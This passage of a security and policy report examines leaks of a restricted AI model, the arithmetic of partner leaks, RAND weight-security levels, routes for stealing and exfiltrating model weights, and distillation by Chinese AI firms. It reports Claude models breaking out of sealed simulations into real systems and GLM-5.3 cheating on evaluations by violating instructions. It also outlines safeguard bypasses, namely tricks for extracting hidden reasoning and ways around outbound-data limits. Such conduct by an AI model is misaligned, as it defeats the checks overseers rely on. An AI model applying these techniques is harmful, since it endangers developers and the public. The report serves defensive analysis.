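The jailbreak explains the government's actions better than an intruder does, though. Anthropic was best placed to examine the accounts and shut out an intruder, but it says officials never mentioned one. Anthropic also says the order did not affect any of its other models. If partners still had Mythos Preview that week, the model the hobbyists had reached remained available. Sacks cited only the jailbreak when he defended the decision in public. The only technical remedy Anthropic has described is a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time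 but would not stop a spy using a partner's password.

The jailbreak was probably minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every model the company tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report, gave a compatible description. She told the Washington Examiner that the prompts produced output that could help find flaws, and test scripts that someone could turn into a working demonstration.

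On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 to return to "certain trusted partners". *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, but Anthropic was still negotiating that day over access for the remaining Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

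Online posts have also claimed that Chinese resellers offered Mythos. Such offers are easy to fake. The group that sold "Claude" access had delivered a different model, and since June resellers have been able to pass off Fable 5 as Mythos to any buyer who does not ask about hacking. Such a post would become useful evidence if someone bought the access and successfully used it for work that Fable 5's safeguards block.

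In the table below, "confirmed" means a party with direct knowledge has acknowledged the claim. "Attributed" means an identifiable person vouches for it or a news report gives some evidence for it. "Unverified" means there is no public evidence for it beyond someone's assertion.

| Claim | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic investigated a report of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through a vendor | Confirmed | Anthropic's statement |
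| A Discord group used the model from 7 April for at least two weeks | Attributed | One Bloomberg source, with screenshots and a live demonstration |
| The same group reached other unreleased Anthropic models | Unverified | The same source's word |
| Amazon researchers got past a safeguard on Fable 5 | Confirmed | Anthropic, which reviewed their report |
| Jassy personally warned the government | Attributed | Several news reports with unnamed sources; Amazon declines to discuss it |
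| Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak | Attributed | Sacks; people close to Anthropic describe the talks differently |
| A China-linked group had access to Mythos | Unverified | One unnamed Semafor source |
| Chinese resellers offered real access to Mythos | Unverified | Online posts |

### Why a long partner list leaks

Even if the Chinese report is wrong, a programme with many partners will probably leak sooner or later, and simple arithmetic shows why. Say that an organisation "leaks" when somebody without permission gets to use the model through it. Let q be the chance that a given organisation leaks in a given month. The chance that it gets through the month safely is then 1 − q. If organisations leak independently of each other, the chance that n of them all get through m months is (1 − q) multiplied by itself nm times. The chance of at least one leak is whatever remains:

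1 − (1 − q)^(nm)

With an illustrative q of 0.5%, an average organisation would leak about once in 17 years. The chance of at least one leak over six months would be 26% with ten organisations and 78% with fifty. The next table shows the six-month chance for other values.

| Monthly chance per organisation | 10 organisations | 50 organisations | 200 organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% | 26% | 70% |
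| 0.5% | 26% | 78% | 99.8% |
| 2% | 70% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

Some numbers recur because the result depends almost entirely on the expected number of leaks, n times m times q. A developer that admits five times as many partners has to make each one five times less likely to leak to keep the same overall risk. With 200 partners, holding the six-month risk at 10% would require each partner to leak no more than about once in 950 years, which no company with thousands of staff and its own contractors can promise.

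Nobody knows the real value of q, the chance that a given organisation leaks in a given month. Glasswing had about 50 partners for the eight weeks between its launch and its expansion, or roughly 100 organisation-months, and one leak became public in that time. Taken at face value, this gives a rate of 1% per organisation per month, but one leak in 100 organisation-months is statistically compatible with anything from about 0.03% to 5%. The estimate also leaves out leaks that nobody noticed. The public leak came through a contractor, so n, the number of organisations with access, is larger than the number of partners.

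The formula also wrongly assumes that organisations leak independently, because many of them use the same cloud companies, login services and contractors. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all fifty partners have perfect security of their own but depend on one vendor with a 0.5% monthly risk. The chance of any leak in six months falls from 78% to 3%, but an intruder who gets in through the vendor may be able to use all fifty accounts.

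More realistically, the vendor's risk adds to the partners' risk. If the vendor has a 2% chance of leaking each month and each partner has a 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one leak over six months is 80% with fifty partners and 34% with ten. Having fewer partners still helps, but the vendor alone has about an 11% chance of leaking over that period.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models that were supposed to be in a sealed simulation broke into real outside systems. The same evaluation partner had built all four tests, and a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. These incidents differ from the one in April, when outsiders got in, but counting them as four independent failures would badly misjudge how often such vendors fail.

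Partners also differ greatly in security. Suppose that 49 of the fifty have a monthly leak risk of 0.1% and one careless partner has a risk of 20.1%, so that the average is still 0.5%. The chance of a leak within six months is then 81%, only slightly higher than before. Removing the careless partner cuts it to 25%, while removing any other partner makes almost no difference. So it makes sense that Anthropic set security requirements for the partners that joined in June, and this probably does more good than slightly shortening the list would.

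Attackers make this worse because they look for careless partners. Publicity also affects the risk. Tim Mackey of the security firm Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing of Mythos was effectively a challenge to outsiders to get in. The company had also published the names of eleven organisations with access to it. Microsoft has had much the same problem with the security firms it tells about flaws in advance. But after a leak becomes known, companies change passwords and check their contractors, so the risk should fall for a while.

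Nearly all of these leaks would let an intruder use the model but not copy it, because a partner holds only a credential, which Anthropic can revoke. An intruder can still do a lot of harm with that access, since the search that found the OpenBSD flaw would easily have fit within the two weeks the Discord group had access.

When Amazon, Google or Microsoft serves Mythos from its own data centres, a copy of the weights is presumably there, because a machine that runs the model must hold them in its memory. An intruder who got deep enough into those systems could steal the model itself.

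## Theft of model weights

The weights of a model with many users exist in many places. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* lists five settings in which a developer has to protect them: training, research, use by its own staff, the service it offers the public, and any copy that another organisation runs on its own premises. A thief has to succeed in only one of these, and the developer may never learn that another copy exists.

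### Attacker classes and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security, and built two matching scales. One ranks hacking operations by the resources behind them, from OC1 to OC5 ("operational capacity"). The other ranks defences from SL1 to SL5 ("security level"). A system at a given security level should withstand operations with the same number.

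| Operations | Who carries them out | Matching defence | What the defender adds at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists, and better hackers who attack at random | SL1 | Ordinary good practice on a modern cloud platform |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | SL2 | Weights only on servers, encrypted, with every copy tracked; outside security reviews |
| OC3 | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 | Few people with access, and software that lets them use the weights but makes copying hard |
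| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups and many intelligence agencies, in their standard work | SL4 | Isolated storage, with limits on outgoing data built into the hardware |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in their few top-priority operations | SL5 | A network cut off from the outside world, except for the copies that serve customers |

The same intelligence service can appear in both of the last two rows. RAND estimates that the top countries can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, while OC5 operations are rare and use dedicated teams that tailor their research to one target. A developer's protection against China or Russia therefore depends partly on how much that government wants the model.

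Each level includes everything below it. RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a capable attacker will probably know ways through some of them that the defender doesn't. RAND defines a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that can "likely" thwart its class of attacker, but an SL5 system only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 it considered SL5 not yet possible, and expected that reaching it would take help from national security agencies. Part of the difficulty is that customers reach these models over the internet, and RAND did not believe that anyone could defend an internet-connected system against a determined, capable state with standard products and practices.

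The lower half of this scheme is better supported than the upper half. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought SL3 would stop everybody, and others thought no system would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Experts who disagree this much cannot all have good evidence, and much of the relevant evidence is secret.

RAND revised the report in June 2024, but only to correct formatting, add acknowledgements and extend an appendix. The classes and levels are still useful. The estimates of what each class can do are much more dated because they predate AI models that can write working exploits. RAND treated a ready supply of zero-days as a mark of the strongest attackers, and its experts disagreed even then about how many attackers had such a supply. A small group with a model like Mythos Preview may now be able to attempt attacks that RAND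 expected only from a large one. Defenders have the same models and can find some of the flaws first, so it is unclear how much attackers have gained overall, but a developer that reached SL3 by 2024 standards should not assume that its security still keeps out every criminal group.

### The main ways in

RAND lists 38 ways to attack, in nine families, and real attackers have used the vast majority of them somewhere. It scored how feasible each one is for each class of attacker. In scoring them, RAND assumed that the victim is an average technology company at SL1, and counted an attack as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. A high score therefore means that one kind of attack is feasible, but it is little guide to the chance of a complete theft.

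An insider may already have most of the access a thief needs. A foreign service can bribe or blackmail an employee, or get one of its own people hired. SL2, as RAND defines it, is not meant to stop insiders. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a major risk. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls to the low tens, but others called that unnecessary or unworkable.

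An outsider with stolen credentials can pass for an insider. The Discord group that used Mythos Preview got in this way, but a contractor's login for querying the model does not give access to the stored weights. To steal them, a thief would have to take over an account with much broader permissions, or start with a limited account and use it to gain them.

Software flaws give attackers a way in without anyone's password, and many of these flaws are old. RAND describes how the breach of LastPass, a company that stores its customers' passwords, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer. The program's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the employee was still running the old version. States also collect zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about, in widely used software and reuse them against many targets. RAND warns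 against judging a company safe just because an attack would cost, say, $500,000 to develop, since a state that has already paid for the attack can use it again for very little.

Model weights can also be stolen through suppliers, which the developer does not run. These include whoever writes the software it builds on, the makers of its equipment and any vendor that holds its information. At SL3, RAND calls for monitoring the whole supply chain, including the air conditioners.

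Physical attacks range from planted devices to armed break-ins. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives whoever planted it full remote control of a machine. Someone who gets into the room where the model is stored could also carry it out on a disk, and network monitoring would not detect this.

Strong defences against one family of methods do not make up for weak defences against another. A developer with excellent software security could still have its weights stolen by a badly vetted employee on the night shift. Eight of the 38 methods are probably out of reach for everyone below OC4, so a company that has only worried about criminals may have no defence against these eight.

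### What is on record

The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed public case of weight theft, and that is still true in December 2026. The year's most serious allegation was Semafor's report that a China-linked group had access to Mythos. That allegation concerned use of the model, and nobody has publicly produced evidence that the group or anyone else copied its weights.

The leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models do not contradict this, because both happened through people the developer had chosen to give the weights to, not through a break-in. Meta had sent its weights to approved researchers, and within days somebody put them online for anyone to download. Mistral blamed an employee of a customer that had early access. Today's closed developers hand out far fewer copies, so such leaks are less likely, though any copy on another organisation's premises carries some of the same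 risk.

Other thefts from AI companies are well documented, and press accounts sometimes confuse them with the theft of a model. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for the benefit of China. He had taken thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of those chips work together. Such documents help a company build the systems used to train models, but they do not contain a model. Prosecutors said he began copying in May 2022, and Google found out only in December 2023. The case shows that an insider at one of the best-defended AI companies could take secrets for China over many months, and it is the best public reason to take seriously the risk that insiders could steal weights.

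A hacker also got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details about the design of its AI. According to Digital Trends, citing a *New York Times* report, the hacker reached a forum where staff discussed new technology but not the systems that hold the GPT code. OpenAI told its employees and board in April 2023. It did not tell the FBI or the public, because no customer data was involved and it believed the hacker was a private individual with no foreign ties. The public learned of the breach from the *Times* in July 2024. A company that kept quiet about stolen messages for over a year might also keep quiet about stolen weights, although that secret would be much bigger and more people would have reason to reveal it.

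### What three researchers reached at OpenAI

The most informative break-in so far was done as research in July 2026. Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini of the security startup Hacktron used Claude to get from OpenAI's public help forum into its internal code in less than 72 hours. OpenAI paid them for reporting the flaw.

The forum runs on Discourse, an outside company's discussion software, which passed uploaded images to a small open-source tool with a serious flaw. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the tool's developers had fixed the flaw about a year earlier, but Discourse, as in the LastPass case, had not adopted the fix. The researchers first used Claude Opus 4.8, which found the flaw but could not turn it into a reliable attack on a normally configured forum. *Researchers used Claude to hack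 OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, they used it to produce a working exploit overnight.

Control of the help forum mattered because people signed in to it with their OpenAI accounts, and a mistake in OpenAI's login system let whoever controlled the forum take over their accounts. Some of these people were OpenAI employees. Bradbury mentions one employee's account, and The Hacker News (2026) mentions several. An employee's account for Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, was connected to the company's private code on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. To prove they had access, the researchers told Codex to propose a harmless change to the private code, and then they stopped.

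Press accounts differ on the month. Deutscher puts these events in June. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) dates the start to 23 July, and 李, in *用魔法打败魔法，OpenAI被Claude“黑了*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, writes that the researchers reported the flaws on 25 July. July must be right, because Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July.

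No published account suggests that the researchers reached the weights, and they say they avoided reading sensitive code. The CBS News headline *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* is exaggerated, because the researchers took over an employee's ChatGPT account, not the model behind ChatGPT.

The researchers had access to a repository that contains "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets", according to *Wall Street Journal* sources relayed by Deutscher. A spy with that access would have read everything, and someone who had stolen model weights could have looked there for the architecture and software needed to run them. The researchers could also propose changes, so a hostile group in their position might have tried to insert harmful code into OpenAI's software, though it would have had to get past whoever reviews such changes.

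OpenAI fixed its side of the problem quickly, about 14 hours after the first report, and according to International Business Times it also cancelled the affected logins. But that report came from the researchers themselves, and in no account of the incident did OpenAI notice them first. In September OpenAI paid them $6,500, presumably far less than a foreign intelligence service would pay for the same access.

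The Hacktron team had three skilled people and a model that anyone can buy, so its resources look like those of a good OC2 or a small OC3 operation. A leading state has thousands of such people and more time. The episode is therefore strong evidence that a determined state could get into a frontier developer's network. It is weaker evidence that a state could steal the weights, which a sensible developer guards more closely than its code because far fewer people need access to them.

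### Which attackers the developers expect to stop

The developers do not claim to be safe from the most capable states. The *Financial Times* reported on security reviews in which OpenAI and Anthropic could keep out crime syndicates but not skilled state hackers, which roughly matches SL3 but not SL4. Anthropic also says that the Russian-speaking group that wanted an unreleased Claude model never reached it, which is a little evidence from practice that criminals can be kept out.

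In May 2025, Anthropic tightened security for its strongest models to stop theft by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, most of its own employees, and states that use broad, untargeted methods. It said the protections did not cover state programmes that target Anthropic specifically with new techniques or recruited insiders, or sophisticated insiders with lasting access to the systems that handle the weights. An intelligence service trying to steal Mythos would almost certainly fall under one of those exceptions.

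Google DeepMind's September 2025 safety framework uses RAND's scale. It recommends minimum security of about SL2 for a model that could give major help to cyberattackers, SL3 for one that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for one that could fully automate such research. SL2 looks low for a model that finds zero-days, because by RAND's definition it protects against opportunists, and a serious criminal group could overcome it. Google's actual defences may well be much better than these minimums.

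OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists the controls that a dangerous model requires, including strict access management and independent audits, but does not promise to stop a particular class of attacker. Such a list is easier to audit than a promise to keep out a state such as China, though outsiders have to guess which level of RAND's scale the controls meet.

All these statements predate Mythos and Opus 5. Since then, the companies have had strong reasons both to improve their security and to keep the details private. A planner at a hospital or bank can reasonably conclude from the statements that an ordinary criminal group is unlikely to steal the weights, and that none of the companies guarantees it could stop a leading intelligence service from doing so.

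### Why the size of the file helps the defender

An intruder who reaches the weights still has to get them out. Frontier models take up terabytes, which RAND regards as an advantage for the defender, since copying or moving so much data is easier to monitor or prevent. The time a transfer takes is

time = size of the file ÷ permitted rate of outgoing data.

At a permitted 10 gigabytes a day, transferring 2 terabytes takes 200 days (2,000 ÷ 10). The following table gives the time for other rates and file sizes.

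| Permitted rate | Kimi K3 (1.56 TB) | 2 TB | 10 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 3.5 hours | 4.4 hours | 22 hours |
| 1 terabyte a day | 1.6 days | 2 days | 10 days |
| 100 gigabytes a day | 16 days | 20 days | 100 days |
| 10 gigabytes a day | 156 days | 200 days | 1,000 days |

Research on compressing weights shortens such estimates.

A slow transfer gives the defender more chances to catch the thief, so even weak monitoring will probably detect a transfer that takes long enough. Suppose the security team has a 1% chance of noticing the intruder each day. The chance that the thief stays hidden for the whole transfer is then 0.99 raised to the power of the number of days, which is 98% for 2 days, 82% for 20 days, and 13% for 200 days.

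Delay also makes stolen weights less valuable. If Mythos Preview's weights took up 2 terabytes, someone who started copying them at 10 gigabytes a day on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the model, would have finished on 24 October. By then Mythos 5 had been out for four and a half months.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits of this kind. Some thought they were extremely useful and had almost no side effects, while others thought they would not work and would badly disrupt normal business. A rough calculation helps explain how both could be right. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so a service that sends 1,000 tokens a day to each of 100 million people sends out 400 gigabytes a day. A company-wide limit of 10 gigabytes a day would shut the service down. The developer can instead divide its machines into 40 groups and allow each group 10 gigabytes a day,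 which adds up to the 400 gigabytes needed for customers' answers.

How long the theft takes then depends on how many groups the thief controls. A thief who controls one group, and uses only a tenth of its allowance to avoid detection, gets 1 gigabyte a day and needs five and a half years to take 2 terabytes. A thief who controls all 40 can take a different piece of the file from each, which at the same rate comes to 40 gigabytes a day and takes 50 days. The limit therefore works very well against a thief who controls one group but much less well against one who controls many, as a top state would try to do.

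The limit is also useless if an intruder can switch it off with a stolen administrator's password, which is why RAND wants it built into the hardware at SL4. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to restrict outgoing traffic from the systems that hold its weights, and called these controls preliminary. It expected to eventually set the limits low enough that a thief would find it very hard to copy the weights out before someone noticed. It has not published the rates, so outsiders cannot tell which row of the table applies.

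Limits on network traffic do not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, or from stealing another copy stored where no such limits apply. RAND therefore recommends that developers, from SL2 upwards, keep all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems. For a model that three large cloud companies also serve, this requires all three to cooperate.

### Whether a state has done it

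One reading of this evidence is that a leading state has probably already stolen a frontier model. The developers do not claim they can prevent it. Three researchers got into OpenAI's code in three days. RAND points out that intruders have got into several American intelligence agencies, which take security more seriously than any technology company does, and that most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years.

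Those facts show that a theft is feasible, but not that one took place. An attempt can fail at any of several stages. If, for illustration, there are four stages and the thief has an even chance at each, one attempt in sixteen would succeed. A state can try again, and ten independent attempts would have a 48% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, though, because a failure that the developer notices makes the next attempt harder. Two people who agree on every fact can therefore reach opposite conclusions if one focuses on the difficulty of a single attempt and the other on a state's persistence.

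A state also has to want the weights enough to mount a major operation for them. By RAND's definition, even the most capable countries carry out only a handful of OC5 operations, so they would have to choose a frontier developer over other targets, such as military commands and foreign ministries. For many purposes a spy doesn't need the weights, because an account with a partner's credentials would find the same flaws with far less effort. A major operation is worthwhile only for a government that needs something it can't get by using the model without possessing the weights, and China is the most likely such government. Ding's theft, which benefited China, shows an interest in American AI technology, though he took the means of building models and not a model.

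The absence of a public case is weak evidence against theft, and its strength depends on how likely such a theft would be to become public. For now, planners can treat possession by a top intelligence service as a real possibility, though far from established, and possession by a criminal group as unlikely.

A stolen copy would also have soon been out of date, because Anthropic released at least four versions of Mythos between April and December 2026. A government that wanted to keep up would have had to steal the model repeatedly or keep a permanent presence inside the company, and the defenders would have had another chance to notice each time it copied the model.

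## Copied and independently built models of similar ability

An attacker who wants working exploits does not need a stolen copy of Mythos if another model writes them about as well. Anyone has been able to download a model that comes close since 4 November 2026, when Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Moonshot model attacked three simulated networks about as well as the restricted model Anthropic gave its partners in June. US agencies say that Moonshot and other Chinese companies keep up mainly by training on the answers of American models.

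### How distillation turns answers into a model

Distillation begins with a large set of prompts, such as programming problems or requests from a company's own users. The company sends them to the model it wants to imitate (the teacher), saves the answers and throws away the bad ones. It then trains its own model (the student) to predict the remaining answers one token at a time. For an answer of n tokens, the training program calculates

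loss = −[ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ],

where p₁ is the probability the student gave to the teacher's first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second after seeing the first, and so on. A token to which the student gave a 10% chance adds 2.3 to the loss, and one to which it gave a 50% chance adds only 0.7. The program changes the student's weights slightly so that the loss falls, then repeats this for the next batch of answers. By the end, the student answers much as the teacher would, often even on prompts it has never seen.

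The student has its own weights and usually its own architecture, and it learned most of its language and knowledge from other text before training on the teacher's answers. Distillation therefore produces a separate model and doesn't give anyone possession of the teacher. The student resembles the teacher on the kinds of prompts the company sent, but it may be much worse at everything else.

The teacher's reasoning is more useful to the student than its final answers, because it shows the steps. Anthropic tries to withhold this reasoning by having Claude return a summary and a coded reference, which Anthropic's servers use to look up the full text later in the conversation. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write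 out its reasoning before answering. Another company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

General reasoning and programming skills transfer well through distillation. Anthropic found in its own research that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or hacking tasks even when the copied exchanges contain little about either. The original model's safeguards do not transfer, and a company that doesn't want them can leave refusals out of the training data.

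Skills are harder to copy when the original model's answers don't show them. Fable 5 routes hacking requests to a weaker model, so anyone who collects its answers gets few examples of its best exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as a reason Kimi K3 did well on general tests but badly on exploits.

Zhipu, known as Z.ai outside China, found a way around this before it released GLM-5.3 in August. Its researchers turned public databases of software flaws into practice hacking problems. After giving up on Fable, they used another American developer's leading model, which Anthropic does not name, to solve the problems, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions.

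### What US agencies and Anthropic allege

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and calls distillation the "core" of their development strategy. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered them.

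The advisory also alleges that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been on sale for only about 18 days when Kimi K3 came out on 16 July (three in June before the US government's order and fifteen in July). A model of Kimi K3's size takes much longer than that to train, so Fable 5's answers could have influenced only the last stages of training.

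Anthropic's collection from the same month doesn't confirm the claim either. Its one case involving Fable was evidently Zhipu's, and the vast majority of the customer requests Moonshot passed to Claude went to Opus. The agencies may know things Anthropic doesn't, for example from cloud companies. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, had already made the same accusation in July, but he works for the same government as the agencies, so that isn't independent confirmation.

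Some of the advisory is careless. It lists models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025", but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Most of the other models on the list are also newer than DeepSeek's R1, which they supposedly helped train. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The mistake does not undermine the general charge, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory for which model helped train which.

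Anthropic's evidence is more specific. It says it has "high confidence" about which companies were behind the campaigns, and it counted the exchanges (one request and one answer each):

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
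| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Not every exchange taught a student model something, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. These counts come from Anthropic, which competes with all five companies, and outsiders cannot check them. But Anthropic can see its own traffic, and the advisory accuses four of the same five companies.

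It is much less clear whether distillation explains most of the Chinese companies' progress. If Alibaba's exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they came to about 300 billion tokens. Large models usually learn from more than ten trillion tokens in their initial training, so even this campaign would have supplied at most about 3% as much text. That text can still matter a great deal because it comes late in training, when the model already knows a lot and the developer is teaching it to solve problems. But it would be of little use to a company that could not already train a strong model.

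The hacking results are also hard to explain by distillation alone. Anthropic has seen no attempt to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, but Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Moonshot may have distilled weaker Claude models or other companies' models. It may also not have needed distillation, since a program can check automatically whether an exploit worked. This lets a developer train its model by having it attack flawed software and reinforcing whatever succeeds. If Moonshot did this, even a perfect defence against distillation would only have delayed an open equivalent of Mythos.

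During the campaigns, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own models' and kept copies for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. One came from a user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military according to Anthropic, who was analysing camera footage to see whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek forwarded requests from someone working with data from an agency associated with Russia's defence ministry. Neither user had any reason to think they were using an American frontier model.

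### How far behind freely available models are

Researchers usually measure the capability gap by testing an open-weight model and finding the first closed model that scored as well. The gap is the time between the two releases. Estimates made this way range from two to ten months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored as well as Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability and found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model of the time, was six to seven months behind the frontier. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the gap at four to seven months,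 down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In May, CAISI (2026) had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

| Estimate | Ability tested | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the leaders since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
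| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. In AISI's short tasks, which each need one hacking skill, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier. It did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier in a long simulated attack. Long attacks also require a model to plan and recover from mistakes, so a model can know the techniques and still get stuck. AISI gives the long attacks less weight because it has fewer of them.

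Public tests probably overstate the ability of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses 17 benchmarks to estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test that they can see, deliberately or not. GLM-5.3's behavior is a more direct reason to distrust some scores. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the testing firm Irregular saw the model succeed in multistage attacks but also violate its instructions in separate evaluations. An attacker would not mind the violations, but a score that a model got by breaking the rules is a less reliable measure of its skill.

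The gap also depends on the measurement date. Raschka's gap grew from 64 days on 4 November to 93 days on 3 December because no open-weight model better than Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in those 29 days. The gap grows by a day each day and drops when someone publishes a stronger open-weight model, so an estimate made on a release day is about as small as the gap gets.

Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, which leaves out Mythos. He adds that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. His figure is useful for choosing a model for office work, but a hospital that wants to know how long it has before criminals can use something like Mythos should use the hacking estimates.

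### When an equivalent of Mythos Preview arrived

Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April, so a lag of six to seven months means that anyone could expect to download an equivalent between 7 October and 7 November. The period would start on 7 August using AISI's range of four to seven months, and the date would be 7 December using CAISI's eight months. Raschka's 64 days would have given 10 June, which was far too early.

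This calculation assumes that open-weight developers take as long to catch up with a big jump as with a small one. AISI warned in July that its figure did not predict whether these developers would match the April jumps made by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. We can now check this against tests run since then.

Kimi K3 fell short of the strongest models when AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it together in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results of two tests. The first used 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The strongest models turned an average of 20 of them into exploits that let an attacker run any code, and Kimi K3 turned none. The second was The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to take over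 in 32 steps. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. Mythos Preview had averaged 22 steps and finished three times in ten when AISI tested it. Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February, had averaged 16, so Kimi K3 was about level on this test with a model five months older.

GLM-5.3 came closer. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". The researchers also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic has an interest in portraying a Chinese rival as dangerous, but also in Mythos looking unmatched, so the admission deserves some weight. Epoch AI's index suggests a larger gap. If GLM-5.3, released in August, trailed by Barry's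 six to seven months, it matched the leading models of January or February, before Mythos Preview.

In a separate Epoch AI experiment, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). It worked out the flaws by reading fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's code but users had not yet received. A victim only had to load a web page, and the attacker could then read files and steal saved passwords. Anthropic's Firefox test of Mythos Preview was too different for a direct comparison.

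Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best candidate so far. AISI compared it with Mythos 5, which is newer than Mythos Preview, on networks with stronger defences than The Last Ones. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the defences included real-time antivirus software and up-to-date machines. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed one of the networks in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 completed it in two. Neither completed the hardest network. AISI didn't need to jailbreak Kimi K3.1 Pro because it never refused a request.

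Ten attempts per model are too few to rank the two. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and two in ten with anywhere from about 3% to 56%, so either model could be considerably better than the other. AISI also hasn't shown that the two write equally good browser exploits, Kimi K3's weakest area. "Comparable" is still a fair description of the results, and AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held.

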